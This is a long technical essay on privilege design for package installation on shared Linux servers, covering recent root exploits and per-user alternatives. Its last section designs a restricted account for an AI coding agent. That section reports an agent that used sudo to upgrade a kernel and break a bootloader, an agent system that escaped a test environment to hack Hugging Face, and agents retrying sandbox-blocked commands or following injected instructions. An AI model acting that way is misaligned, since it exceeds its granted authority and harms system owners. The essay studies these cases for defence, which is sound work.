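Each request includes flags that control how PackageKit carries it out. One flag asks for a simulation, and another asks PackageKit to download packages without installing them. Neither operation should modify the system, so PackageKit doesn't ask polkit about them. But the flags could change between that decision and the work itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-41651 Detail* lists three bugs that together made this possible:

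- PackageKit accepted new flags for a transaction that it had already authorised or started.
- It rejected the out-of-order call that brought them, but silently, and only after it had stored the new flags.
- It read the flags when the work began, so it didn't necessarily use the ones it had authorised.

A request that PackageKit had let through as harmless could therefore run as a real installation. The user could supply the package herself, and its scripts ran as root.

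The attack worked reliably within seconds. OSV's *CVE-2026-41651* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity at 8.8 out of 10, with low complexity and no action needed from another person. Deutsche Telekom confirmed the attack on default installations of several Ubuntu releases, Debian 13, Fedora 43 and Rocky Linux 10.1, with both APT and DNF.

Some administrators may not have known they were exposed. PackageKit starts on demand, so it doesn't always appear in a list of running processes. It is also an optional dependency of Cockpit, a web interface for managing servers, so it can be installed on a machine that nobody uses as a desktop.

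#### How old the flaw was

The affected versions are 1.0.2 to 1.3.4. Deutsche Telekom says version 1.0.2 came out more than twelve years before the disclosure, while Paganini (2026), in *12-year-old Pack2TheRoot bug lets Linux users gain root privileges*, says the flaw is nearly twelve years old.

PackageKit's own records point to about eleven and a half years. Hughes announced version 1.0.1 on 21 October 2014 (*PackageKit 1.0.1 released!*) and version 1.0.3 on 10 November 2014 (*PackageKit 1.0.3 released!*). The list of changes has no entry for 1.0.2, but OSV's list of affected versions includes a source-code tag for it. Version 1.0.2 presumably dates from the three weeks between the announcements.

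#### How the team found it

In 2013, Fedora chose a default that let PackageKit's command-line tool install a package on Fedora Workstation without a password. The researchers noticed this behavior, and in 2025 they began to investigate whether somebody could abuse it to install arbitrary packages. They used Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, and steered its research. They then reviewed and verified the finding by hand before reporting it.

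Deutsche Telekom doesn't say how much of the work the model did, or how long the same people would have needed without it. But the flaw had been in public source code for more than a decade, in a program that installs software as root.

#### From the report to the public exploit

- **8 April 2026:** The team reports the flaw privately to Red Hat and the PackageKit project.
- **10 April:** PackageKit's maintainer, Matthias Klumpp, replies that the report is plausible.
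- **13 April:** Klumpp drafts a patch.
- **15 April:** The team informs Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and shares the patch with Canonical and Red Hat.
- **19 April:** Other distributions receive the patch and the planned date through a private mailing list.
- **22 April:** PackageKit 1.3.5 fixes the flaw, and the team discloses it.
- **23 April:** A working exploit appears on GitHub.
- **29 April:** The team publishes the technical details.

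In *CVE-2026-41651*, Klumpp (2026) kept his announcement vague to give people time to update, but warned that the patch was "already a huge tell". An exploit appeared the next day. An administrator who updates weekly would have left the machine open to attack by any user for several days.

The version number alone doesn't show whether a machine is safe, because distributions added the fix to older versions. Debian fixed the flaw in 1.3.1-1+deb13u1 for Debian 13, and Fedora fixed it in 1.3.4-3. For machines that couldn't update, Deutsche Telekom published a polkit rule that immediately refuses PackageKit install requests from everyone except root. With this rule, graphical software managers can't install anything, but administrators can still use the package manager through sudo.

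A successful attack also crashes PackageKit and leaves an error in the system log. systemd restarts the daemon at the next request, so users may not notice, but an administrator can search the log for the error.

PackageKit had failed in related ways before. Debian's changelog mentions a 2018 flaw that let ordinary users install signed packages, and an October 2020 correction that made the APT backend always treat package files on disk as untrusted. In August 2023, Debian enabled all of PackageKit's automatic tests except the daemon's, because those needed root and a special configuration. The daemon tests cover the part of the program that contained Pack2TheRoot, though it isn't clear that they would have caught it.

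### Approval has to bind to the request that runs

In Pack2TheRoot, PackageKit approved one request and carried out another. According to Debian's changelog, the fix stops callers from invoking methods again on transactions that are no longer new. A caller who wants something different now has to start a new transaction, which PackageKit authorises separately.

An install service can follow the same rule by copying the complete request into its own memory before checking anything, then using that copy for every check, the log entry and the apt-get command. Nothing the caller sends afterwards can alter the request. The small service described above reads one line and ignores everything after it, so it never processes a second message.

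A service is safer if it runs simulated installations and removals under an account without privileges. Otherwise, a simulate-only flag is safe only if all the code that later handles the request honours it. According to PackageKit's release notes, its backend for the urpmi package manager only began to implement simulation and download-only requests in version 1.0.4, and its backend for another, alpm, began to honour simulation when removing packages in 1.0.5. apt-get doesn't need root to simulate an installation, and if the service mistakenly treated a simulation as a real installation, the unprivileged process would fail to install anything.

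A setuid helper gets part of this protection from the kernel, which copies the arguments into the new process, where the caller can't change them. But the helper approves only a package name, such as "gfortran", and apt-get chooses the version and dependencies later. A stricter helper could first simulate the installation, compare the full list of packages and versions with one that the administrator has approved, and then request exactly those versions. The packages could still change after the package manager had checked them, as in the APT flaw CVE-2026-109518.

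A sudo rule names a path, so it applies to whatever file is there when the user runs it. If anybody except root can write to the script or to a directory above it, they can change what the rule lets users run. The administrator can also put a checksum of the file in the rule, and sudo then won't run the file if it has changed.

### The sudo flaws of June 2025

Rich Mirch of the security company Stratascale disclosed two flaws in sudo on 30 June 2025. The more serious, CVE-2025-32463, is rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity and affected versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17. It involved an option to run a command with a different directory as the top of the file system. From version 1.9.14, sudo switched to that directory while it was still checking its rules, so a user could put configuration there that made sudo load the user's code as root.

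A user could exploit this without any sudo rule, so the forty-account server was exposed even if its administrator had written only one narrow rule, or none. Version 1.9.17p1 undid the change and deprecated the option, which a later version is meant to remove. In September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

The other flaw, CVE-2025-32462, was less severe than PackageKit's Pack2TheRoot but resembles it. In both, an option for a harmless query affected the authorisation of a real operation. Organisations sometimes share one sudo configuration among many machines, with some rules that apply only to certain ones. sudo had an option meant only for listing what a user could do on another machine, but it also accepted that option when running commands, so a user could run a command on one machine under a rule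 meant for another. The flaw had been in sudo for about twelve years, since version 1.8.8, and 1.9.17p1 fixed it too.

### snap-confine and the move away from setuid root

snap is Ubuntu's format for applications that include their own libraries and run in a sandbox. The sandbox is the work of snap-confine, a privileged program that runs whenever an ordinary user starts one of these applications. The security company Qualys found two ways to gain root through it in 2026.

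Qualys' *CVE-2026-3888* (2026) describes the flaw disclosed on 17 March. snap-confine relied on a directory in /tmp, the shared area for temporary files. Another part of the system deletes that directory after it has gone unused for 30 days on Ubuntu 24.04, or 10 days on later releases. A user who waited for the deletion could put her own directory in its place, and snap-confine would trust the contents. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3888* (2026) likewise attributes the flaw to the combination of snapd, the service that manages snap applications, and the automatic cleaning of temporary files.

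Qualys rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 and says default installations of Ubuntu Desktop 24.04 and later were affected. Canonical fixed it in snapd 2.75 and in updates to the snapd versions that the affected releases use. Neither program was wrong by itself, so a reviewer who read only snap-confine could easily have missed the flaw.

The second flaw came from an attempt to make snap-confine safer. In recent releases, Canonical had replaced its setuid bit with file capabilities. The program then no longer ran as user 0, though according to Qualys' *CVE-2026-8933* (2026) it still had nearly all of root's power. Files it created now belonged briefly to the user who had started it, who could interfere with them before the program transferred them to root.

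Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-8933* (2026) confirms that the flaw affects only the versions with capabilities, not those with the setuid bit, and also rates it 7.8. The flaw affected default installations of Ubuntu Desktop 25.10, 26.04, and 24.04 with current updates. Canonical released fixed packages when Qualys disclosed it on 21 July. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Ubuntu snap-confine Vulnerability Enables Local Root Access*, Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo said that least privilege "is not a property of a binary alone" and depends on the whole sequence of operations around it.

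Giving an install helper capabilities instead of the setuid bit would gain very little. The package manager has to create files owned by root anywhere on the system and run scripts written to run as root, so the helper would need almost every capability.

Services in the same part of Ubuntu have had flaws too. Ubuntu's notice *Snapd* lists several fixes, including one for a flaw that let a snap application get a user's scrambled password from a system service. While reviewing Ubuntu 25.10, Qualys found a check-to-use race in a new version of `rm`, the command that deletes files. A user could exploit it when a scheduled job ran the command as root. The new version was written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors but not races over files. Ubuntu went back to the older version before the release.

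### One kernel flaw, reached through both designs

Setuid programs and services both depend on the kernel to protect them from other processes. Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026) describes a flaw in this protection that had been in Linux since November 2016. For a brief moment while a privileged process was giving up its privileges and ending, another process could copy the files and connections the first still had open. An attacker could then use them from an ordinary account.

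Qualys wrote four exploits to measure the consequences:

| Program attacked | Type | What the attacker got |
|---|---|---|
| chage, which changes password expiry dates | Setuid or setgid program | The file of scrambled passwords |
| ssh-keysign, part of the remote login software | Setuid program | The machine's private keys |
| pkexec, polkit's counterpart to sudo | Setuid program | Commands as root |
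| accounts-daemon, which manages account details | Root service | Commands as root |

Three of the four are setuid programs, but this doesn't show that setuid programs are more exposed, because Qualys took its examples from its earlier research and didn't survey every privileged program. no_new_privs should stop an attacker from using those three, because they would start without elevated privileges, but it wouldn't protect accounts-daemon. The install helper described earlier probably wasn't a useful target, because it switches all its IDs to root and never gives them up. That wouldn't have helped the administrator much, since the user could have attacked chage instead.

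The Hacker News (2026) reports a severity score of 5.5, much lower than Pack2TheRoot's, although both flaws let an ordinary user run commands as root. On a machine with many local users, the lower score isn't a good reason to postpone an update.

Qualys reported the flaw on 11 May 2026, and the kernel's developers published a fix three days later. As with PackageKit, somebody soon built an exploit from the public patch, so Qualys released the full details on 20 May, earlier than planned. Administrators who couldn't update at once could restrict debugging to root, which blocked the known exploits. On a server where people write software, this also stops users from attaching a debugger to a running program. Qualys recommends replacing the machine's private keys if untrusted people had accounts on it while it was vulnerable.

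### Choosing for the shared server

Neither setuid programs nor services have a good enough record for an administrator to trust one just because of its type. These incidents can't show which type fails more often, because researchers chose where to look and the programs differ greatly in size and age, but they do show different kinds of mistake. sudo loaded configuration from a directory the caller had chosen, and a service that takes only messages is much less exposed to that. PackageKit confused one call with a later one, which can hardly happen in a program that handles a single request and exits.

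A service that systemd starts afresh for each connection avoids much of both problems, because it gets a clean environment and has no earlier request that could be mixed up with the current one. For a new program, this makes it a safer design than a setuid helper. The claim that neither type is inherently safer is a fair warning about existing software, but it goes too far if it means that the choice makes no difference.

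Still, adding a service doesn't remove the setuid programs already on the machine. Users who can run sudo, passwd and pkexec can attack any flaw in them, whichever design the administrator picks for installing compilers. Avoiding the setuid bit brings its full benefit only where users run under no_new_privs or the administrator has also removed the other setuid programs.

On an ordinary server that already has sudo, a rule for a fixed script is therefore probably the best choice. It adds one line of policy and a short script, but no new setuid program. The socket service is better for accounts that run under no_new_privs, where sudo can't work. A setuid helper makes sense mainly on small systems that have neither sudo nor systemd, such as kzl's containers. PackageKit is convenient on a desktop whose user is also its administrator, but on a server it gives users a large interface for a task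 that needs only a package name. If nothing on the server depends on it, the administrator should remove it.

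## Can users get the software without any installer running as root?

All of these designs run a package manager as root at an ordinary user's request, and some people think that is itself a mistake. In November 2022, Patrice Duroux proposed a class of Debian packages that any user, or a chosen group, could install without asking an administrator. In the debian-user thread *a two cent suggestion*, Paul Wise replied on 1 December that application sandboxes like Flatpak seemed to serve this goal better, and that somebody could probably convert Debian packages to Flatpak's format. A participant called tomas suggested trusting the users instead, by giving them all sudo and having safeguards in place for when things get messed up.

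Giving everyone sudo may suit five colleagues with good backups, but on the forty-account server, an attacker who stole any one password would have root. Wise's answer is harder to dismiss, because the user with the Fortran project needs a compiler she can run, and it doesn't have to be in /usr/bin.

### Installing into a home directory

A Debian package is an archive of files, so a user can unpack one in her home directory without any privileges. *uapt-get* (alexmyczko, 2016) is a shell script that does this. She then has to add the new program directory to PATH, the variable that lists where her shell looks for programs, and the new library directory to a similar variable for the linker. *apt-local* does much the same with symbolic links. According to its documentation, the results are often "hit-or-miss".

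One reason is that Debian builds its packages for fixed locations. A program may look for its data in /usr/share, and the maintainer scripts that finish the setup don't run as root, if they run at all. But that also means a user can't gain root through those scripts, which was Benson's worry. Setuid files do no harm here either, because the user owns the files she unpacks. If she unpacks Sympa, its setuid programs run with the user ID she already has.

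*Non Privileged User Package Management*, a 2009 Linux Symposium paper by Gonthier and Pigeon, proposed a way to make this work properly. Packages would become relocatable, meaning they would run from any directory, and each user would have a package database that dpkg would read along with the system's. Gonthier and Pigeon thought the only serious objection was the work of converting the packages and repositories. Seventeen years later, dpkg still has no per-user databases.

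Conda and Spack avoid the conversion by using their own packages. Conda downloads ready-made programs into an "environment", a directory that the user owns, and adjusts the paths inside them to match. Spack, which is common on research clusters, usually compiles programs from source and gives every version its own directory. Both offer Fortran compilers. Neither needs root or a setuid program, so they also work under no_new_privs. A malicious package can still read and delete everything the user can, but it has no more power than a program she downloaded herself.

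Flatpak can install an application for the whole machine, through a root service that uses polkit to check authorization, or for one user. A per-user install needs no root service and puts the application and the libraries it shares with other Flatpaks in a hidden directory in the user's home. Flatpak runs the application in a sandbox with limited access to the user's files. This suits a graphical editor or a web browser but is awkward for a compiler, which has to work with the other tools in the user's terminal and read whatever directory the project is in. Wise's answer therefore covers only some of the packages people ask for.

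### Nix and Guix

Nix and Guix are package managers for people who want both private choice and shared copies. On a shared machine, users send their requests to a daemon, which usually runs as root. It keeps all packages in one directory, the store, where only the daemon can write. Suppose two users both want gfortran from Nix:

1. The first user's client computes a name for the package from everything that goes into building it, including the source code, compiler options and dependencies. The name begins with a long hash, so a different version has a different name.
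2. The client sends the request to the daemon over a local socket.
3. If the store doesn't contain that name, the daemon downloads a ready-made copy signed with a key the administrator trusts. If there isn't one, it runs the build under a special build account, isolated from the rest of the machine.
4. The daemon removes any setuid bits and write permissions from the result and registers it in the store.
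5. The client adds gfortran to the first user's profile, a set of symbolic links that her PATH includes.
6. When the second user asks for the same package, the daemon finds it in the store, and only his profile changes.

A Nix package can't overwrite another one, start a system service or run a script as root. Users can therefore choose from thousands of packages, or write their own, without the allowlist that an install helper needs. Nix does have a separate list of trusted users who can change important daemon settings, and adding someone to it is practically the same as giving them root.

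The daemon still runs as root, and by default it accepts builds from every user on the machine. NixOS's *Nix security advisory* describes another confused deputy flaw, from April 2026, in how the daemon registered downloads with a known checksum. A user's build could leave a symbolic link where the daemon expected to write the result. The daemon would then follow the link outside the build's isolated area and overwrite the target file as root.

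A month later, on 4 May, *Nix/Lix* (Weinelt, 2026) announced memory errors in the daemons of Nix and its community-maintained fork, Lix, along with fixes. According to NixOS's *Security Advisory*, anyone allowed to connect to the daemon could run code as root, but Guix was not affected. *Local privilege escalation in Lix and Nix* (GERBET, 2026) later explained that the two projects' flaws had different causes but were discovered at around the same time.

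Guix has had flaws of its own that let an attacker take over a build account instead of root. *Build User Takeover Vulnerability (CVE-2024-52867)*, from Guix, warns that an attacker could use such an account to alter the result of any build. On a shared machine this is nearly as bad as taking over root, because other users then run the altered program. OSV's *CVE-2025-59378* (2025) describes a flaw that let a user get a build account to create a setuid program, which gave the user that account's privileges even after the build had ended.

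| Flaw | Service | What a local user could gain | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-52867 | Guix | Any build account, and control over build results | Upgraded daemon |
| CVE-2025-59378 | Guix | A build account | Commit 1618ca7 |
| CVE-2026-39860 | Nix | Root | 2.28.6, 2.29.3, 2.30.4, 2.31.4, 2.32.7, 2.33.4 and 2.34.5 |
| GHSA-vh5x-56v6-4368 | Nix | Root | Released in May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-44028 | Lix | Root | Released in May 2026 |

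Fixes can take a long time to reach people who installed Nix or Guix from their distribution. In late April 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-39860* still listed the Nix packages in Debian 11, 12 and 13 as vulnerable. Only Debian 13's version, 2.26.3, is in the range of affected versions that NixOS gives, so the packages in Debian 11 and 12 may be safe from this flaw. Debian's *CVE-2025-59378* listed no fixed Guix package in May 2026, eight months after OSV published the flaw.

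An administrator can reduce the exposure by letting only one group connect to the daemon, or by running the daemon on a different machine. The Guix project reports that a 2021 privilege escalation flaw (CVE-2021-27851) didn't affect setups that reach the daemon over the network, as clusters usually do. An attacker who takes over that other machine could still alter the packages that everybody uses.

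A hostile user could gain about as much by attacking a Nix daemon as by exploiting PackageKit in Pack2TheRoot. With Nix, though, the user can get root only if the daemon has a bug, whereas with an unrestricted install helper, a bug in any package in the repository can be enough.

### Root inside a container

Some software works only if a normal package manager installs it in the normal directories. A rootless container provides its own set of those directories. It relies on user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own table of user IDs. A process can have ID 0 inside the namespace while the kernel treats it as user 1004 everywhere else. When apt-get runs there, the maintainer scripts behave as if they were root, and a setuid-root program runs as user 1004, but none of them can change the server's own /usr.

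Packages often create accounts for their services, so a container needs more than one ID. McVittie, in *Unprivileged containers on porterboxes*, proposed that Debian give each developer a block of 65,536 extra IDs, starting at the developer's own ID times 65,536. His ID is 2912, so his block would run from 190,840,832 to 190,906,367. The administrator records the blocks in a file that only root can write, and a small privileged program, newuidmap, reads the file and sets up the ID mapping for the user. On Debian this program is setuid root, so a rootless container normally depends on the kind of narrow helper it seems to replace. Because newuidmap is setuid, a user under no_new_privs can map only her own ID, and many packages then fail to install.

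User namespaces also make the kernel easier to attack. A user who is root in a namespace can reach code for mounting file systems and configuring networks that is otherwise open only to real root, and a bug in that code can give her root on the whole machine. In an older forum discussion, *Are unprivileged containers really safe?*, one participant wrote that Ubuntu had shipped the feature to millions of users for over seven years and that it had "not really been an issue". Ubuntu has since changed its default, and from version 24.04 it restricts which programs may use user namespaces fully.

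### Debian's porter machines

Debian has had to choose between an install helper and user namespaces for its own servers. Developers use its porter machines, which have unusual processors, to find out why a package fails on such hardware. Building a package requires its build dependencies, the compilers and libraries that the build uses, but only the administrators have root. According to the Debian Wiki, all Debian developers have access by default, and others can ask for guest accounts.

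At first, developers asked by email for packages to be installed in a chroot, a directory that contains a complete Debian system and that a process can treat as the top of the file system. Debian's *Chroot Install Request Guidelines* told them how to write the subject line so that the administrators could sort the requests, and to name one source package instead of a long list. The people who handled the requests used apt-in-chroot, a script they ran through sudo. Debian's *Small Howto for porter chroot maintainers* says that the script allowed only a limited set of apt commands.

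A later command, the dd-schroot-cmd that Kalnischkies praised, let developers make the installations themselves, as Debian explains in its guide to the machines:

1. The developer starts a session with schroot, a setuid program that creates a fresh chroot for her and records her as its owner.
2. From outside the chroot, she runs dd-schroot-cmd with the session's name and an apt-get command. The guide shows four of these commands: refresh the catalogue, upgrade the chroot, install a package's build dependencies, and install a named package.
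3. The helper looks up the session. It stops if it can't find the session's definition, as a developer discovered in *dd-schroot-cmd on exodar.debian.net* (2016), or if somebody else owns the session. The ownership check appears in a part of the source code that G..e (2014), in *dd-schroot-cmd on hurd boxes*, included in a patch.
4. Before an upgrade or an installation of build dependencies, it asks "Do it for real". apt-get then makes the changes inside the chroot.
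5. The developer ends the session, and schroot deletes the chroot.

McVittie didn't know how the command gets root privileges, but presumed setuid was involved somewhere. Julien (2014) pointed developers to the source, which Debian kept in the public repository that held its servers' configuration.

This is a working example of the install helper, and it is stricter than a sudo rule for apt-get. Developers can install anything in Debian's archive but not a package file of their own. Options that work in apt-get may not work through the helper. In 2014, a developer couldn't get packages from Debian's experimental branch by using apt-get's usual option. Palfrader (2014), in *schroot, apt-get and experimental*, made the same kind of request work by naming fifteen packages individually, each followed by a slash and the branch name.

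But dd-schroot-cmd has no allowlist, and its chroots don't confine root. A process running as root in a chroot is also root on the machine, and McVittie wrote that giving developers root in the chroot would be equivalent to giving them root on the real system. A hostile developer could presumably install Sympa there and attack its setuid programs, which belong to real root. Debian can accept this risk because it knows its developers and already trusts them to publish packages, but a university doesn't have the same reasons to trust forty students. The chroot does prevent accidental damage, since a broken package affects only one developer's temporary copy.

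The rule against local packages caused the most trouble. Michael (2020), in *Running autopkgtest on porter boxes*, wrote a script to run Debian's package tests on these machines, but it could test only packages that were already in the archive. Puydt (2024), in *Porterbox*, suspected that a library was breaking another package on IBM's POWER processors. He could compile a newer version of the library there but couldn't install it to check. He didn't think that running random code as root was a security issue in an environment he would delete the same day. wRAR (2024), replying in the thread, could think of no reason for the rule other than security. If McVittie is right about chroots, the rule is necessary, because a malicious script could do harm before the environment was deleted.

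Stéphane (2024) suggested user namespaces. He understood that Debian's administrators were reluctant to enable them, and asked for an exception for the porter machines. In the same thread, McVittie (smcv, 2024) described a trade-off. Enabling namespaces would expose the machines to some kernel flaws they were protected from, but keeping setuid programs like schroot, and chroots full of setuid files owned by real root, exposed them to attacks that rootless containers would stop.

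Debian then moved towards namespaces. *What's new in sbuild/trixie* (josch, jspricke and zeha, 2025) reports that all of Debian's official build machines switched in October 2024 to the "unshare" mode of sbuild, Debian's tool for building packages in a clean environment. *Misc Developer News (#60)* (2024) explains that the builds now run as a non-root user and have no network access. Support on the porter machines was still planned in July 2025, but by July 2026 Debian's guide described it before schroot. A developer can now start an sbuild session, become root inside it, and use apt as she likes. She should also be able to install her own builds, which is what Puydt wanted. The guide still documents schroot and dd-schroot-cmd, so for now the machines have both kinds of exposure. Debian will get the full benefit McVittie described only when it removes the setuid tools.

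### What stays with the administrator, and what the alternatives cost

None of these methods can change the machine itself. A kernel module or driver runs inside the shared kernel, and a user namespace doesn't give permission to load one. McVittie also excluded bootloaders and, usually, container tools, because an unprivileged container often can't run inside another. A user who only wants to test such software can use a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. She needs access to /dev/kvm, the device file for hardware virtualisation, to run it at a useful speed. Debian LTS's *Technical workflows* recommends complete virtual machines because they match end users' kernel and the rest of their environment.

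Users without root can run system services only in a limited way. A user can run a database from her home directory for her own project, but she can't normally give it a network port below 1024. Anyone else who used the database would depend on a program that she can stop or alter at any time.

Private copies also take up disk space. If a compiler and its libraries take up one gigabyte, forty users who each install them use forty gigabytes, but the files belong to the users, so disk quotas apply. Gonthier and Pigeon suggested installing packages for a group of users to avoid some of the duplication. Nix and Guix share identical copies but keep old versions until somebody deletes them. On a typical installation, root owns the store, so it doesn't count toward the users' quotas.

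Security updates are a bigger problem. When Debian fixes a library in /usr, one upgrade protects everyone on the server, but it doesn't update the copies in forty Conda environments or inside a container, which the administrator may not know exist. An old compiler in a home directory is mostly a risk to its owner, but the risk is bigger if the old program opens files from strangers or listens on the network, because an attacker can use it to get into the account and then look for a way to become root.

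The administrator also gives up control over which programs people run. Gonthier and Pigeon wanted the package manager to enforce a policy on private installations, but a user can bypass it by downloading a program's source and compiling it. The administrator could forbid programs from running in home directories, though on a server where people write software, this would also stop them from running their own programs.

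If only one person needs a compiler, the critics of the helper are right, and the administrator should suggest Conda or Spack before writing a helper. The helper is still useful when many people need the same package and the administrator wants one copy that receives Debian's updates.

| What the user needs | Least privilege that meets the need | What could still give a hostile user root |
|---|---|---|
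| A compiler, library or command-line tool for her own project | None; she uses Conda or Spack, or builds it in her home directory | Nothing new |
| A graphical application for herself | None to install it; she uses Flatpak's per-user mode | A flaw in the sandbox's setuid program or in user namespaces, depending on the system |
| Many packages in several versions, with shared copies | Permission to send requests to a Nix or Guix daemon | A flaw in the daemon |
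| A Debian package that needs the standard directories, or one she built herself | Root inside a user namespace | A flaw in the kernel or in newuidmap |
| A test of a kernel, driver or bootloader | Access to /dev/kvm for a virtual machine | A flaw in the kernel's virtualisation code |
| One copy of an ordinary program for everyone, with the distribution's updates | Permission to request names on a short allowlist | A flaw in the helper, the package manager or a listed package |
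| A driver, kernel module or service for the whole machine | None; the administrator installs it | Nothing new, because the user can't start the installation |

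## How would the pattern restrict an AI agent's account?

Suppose the user with the Fortran project, number 1004, gives part of the work to a coding agent, which is a language model connected to a shell. The agent runs a command, reads the output, and then either runs another or ends the task. Eventually a build fails because a library is missing, and the obvious next step is to install it. An agent that maintains machines needs the package manager even more often, because installing updates is a large part of that job.

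Unless restricted, a local agent can do whatever its user can. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen says this of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the user can run sudo without a password, the agent also has root.

### An agent with sudo

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the best-known accident of this kind. He had written a wrapper that let Anthropic's model Claude run shell commands and see their output. According to his post, quoted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot*, he asked the agent to connect over SSH, as the user "buck", to a computer on his network whose address he didn't know, then walked away and forgot about it.

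The agent found the computer and logged in without a password, because Shlegeris used SSH keys. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* says the "buck" account also had sudo rights. The agent upgraded several packages, including the kernel, and investigated why APT was taking so long. When the machine still didn't have the new kernel, the agent edited the bootloader's configuration, and the computer no longer started.

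Nobody attacked the machine, and Shlegeris noticed what was happening and let it continue because it amused him. The story is therefore weak evidence about what agents do under supervision, but it shows the harm an unnecessary permission can do. The task needed the SSH key but not sudo. With an install helper instead of sudo, the agent could have added a listed package but couldn't have upgraded the kernel or edited the bootloader configuration.

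More serious cases have followed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven attacks on agents, including one that made the coding agent Amp run arbitrary commands and one that extracted secrets from another agent, Devin. In July 2026, an agent system built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes the system as pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark far beyond what the researchers intended. Unlike Shlegeris's agent, which met no barrier, this system got past one built to contain it.

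### How an agent differs from a human user

An agent can send requests much faster than a person. In a loop, it can ask for three hundred packages in a few minutes, while a student might ask for three in a term. That many requests can block the service for everybody else or fill the log with so many entries that nobody will read them.

An attacker may also control an agent through prompt injection, by putting instructions in a web page, a bug report or a project's documentation that the model follows as if they came from its user. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is hard to prevent because agents often have to follow instructions they come across. A project's installation guide might include an instruction to install a certain library first, and a useful agent does so. The same instruction looks no different in a malicious project. This makes the agent a confused deputy, because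 it uses its owner's authority to carry out a stranger's instructions. The administrator should therefore plan for an account that an outsider can sometimes control.

A model may invent a package name that sounds right. It may also look for a workaround when a request is refused, and Anthropic has built this behaviour into its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic, when the sandbox blocks a command, Claude analyses the failure and may retry the command outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the retry needs approval from the user, approval from a second model, or no approval, and a setting disables these retries. People look for workarounds too, but a student usually has some idea which ones would annoy the administrator.

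Some researchers doubt that a fixed list can restrict an agent properly. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the least privilege an agent needs depends on its task. An agent commenting on one issue in a project's tracker needs access only to that page and its comment box, but its next task may require something else. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that handwritten access rules quickly become inadequate when an agent's plans keep changing.

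This is a good objection for emails and bank payments, where the same action can be right for one task and harmful for the next, but it matters less for packages. Installing gfortran on the server is harmless whether or not today's task needs it, so a fixed list can set an upper limit on what the agent may install for any task. Checking a list also produces the same result every time. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that if a model does the checking and correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%.

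### One design for the account

The administrator creates a separate account for the agent, user 1050, with no password. A sudo rule lets user 1004 start the agent program as user 1050 without giving her root access. The agent works on its own copy of the project, and she fetches its changes when she wants them.

User 1050 has no sudo rules and doesn't belong to wheel. It must also stay out of the group that may use Docker, since access to Docker's socket is practically the same as root. The owner's home directory is closed to other accounts, so the agent can't read her SSH keys. Some systems create home directories that everybody can read, so the administrator should check. If the agent has to upload code, it gets its own key, which works for only one repository. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Willison quotes Anthropic's reason for such a rule: credentials that never enter the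 sandbox can't leak from it.

For packages, the agent uses the small socket service described earlier, with settings for its own account. They might look like this:

```
account          1050
allowlist        /etc/pkghelper/allowed
requests         10 per hour, including refused ones
installed size   2 GB per week
free disk space  at least 20 GB must remain
off the list     ask the administrator, at most 3 waiting
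```

The agent can use the same package list as people, because the administrator chose the packages with a hostile user in mind. The service has to enforce the size limit because the agent's disk quota covers only files the agent owns.

The service writes its log to a file that only root can change and sends a copy to another machine. This log shows which packages the agent requested but not why. To find out whether a web page prompted a request, the administrator also needs a record of the agent's session. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes keeping such agent logs for the company's own use of Codex. If the agent program stores its record in 1050's home directory, the agent could edit it, so a copy should also be kept somewhere the agent can't change it.

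The separation no longer protects user 1004 when she runs the agent's code under her own account. A test program that the agent wrote can then read her keys. She should run tests as user 1050, or read the agent's changes before running them herself.

### An allowed request, a refused one and an escalated one

While building the project, the agent finds that LAPACK, a linear algebra library, is missing. It asks for liblapack-dev, which is on the list.

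1. The agent's client sends the name to the service, which learns from the kernel that the caller is user 1050.
2. The name passes the usual checks and is on the list, and this is only the third request in the hour.
3. An unprivileged process simulates the installation. The new packages fit within the size limit, and enough disk space would remain.
4. The service runs apt-get, logs the result and returns OK. The agent repeats the build.

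The project also reads files in NetCDF, a format for scientific data. The agent asks for "libnetcdf-fortran-dev", a plausible name that doesn't exist in Debian. The service doesn't find the name on the list or in the package catalogue, so it logs the request and returns NO_SUCH_PACKAGE without notifying anyone. If the agent kept guessing, the service would refuse its eleventh request of the hour without looking up the name.

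The agent searches the catalogue, which needs no privileges, and finds the package's real name, libnetcdff-dev. That package isn't on the list.

1. The service simulates the installation and saves the exact packages and versions as request 17, in a directory that only root can open. It returns WAITING, and the agent continues with other work.
2. The administrator receives a message with the account, the packages, their size, and any scripts, services or setuid files in them. The service takes all of this from the packages themselves.
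3. She approves request 17 from her own account, with a command that user 1050 can't run.
4. The service repeats the simulation. If the packages or versions have changed, it asks her again. Otherwise it installs exactly what she approved.
5. The next time the agent asks about request 17, it gets OK.

The agent can't attach a reason to its request. A reason would sometimes help the administrator, but an attacker who controlled the agent could use it to mislead her. If other people might want the package, she can add it to the list so that nobody has to ask for it again.

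Both Codex and Claude Code can use a second model instead of a person to judge such requests. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's reviewer, which refuses critical-risk requests and requires clear authorisation from the user for high-risk ones. If the review itself fails, the action doesn't run. A reviewer like this could sort the administrator's queue, but she should still decide each request herself, because every approval lets new scripts run as root on a machine that forty people share.

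If she says no, the agent may try something else.

| What the agent tries | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| sudo | Fails, and sudo logs the attempt | No rule for user 1050 |
| Logging in elsewhere with the owner's keys | Fails | Permissions on her home directory |
| Starting a root container through Docker | Fails | Group membership |
| Guessing more package names | Fails after ten requests | The hourly limit |
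| Unpacking or compiling the library in its home directory | Works | Quota and network rules |
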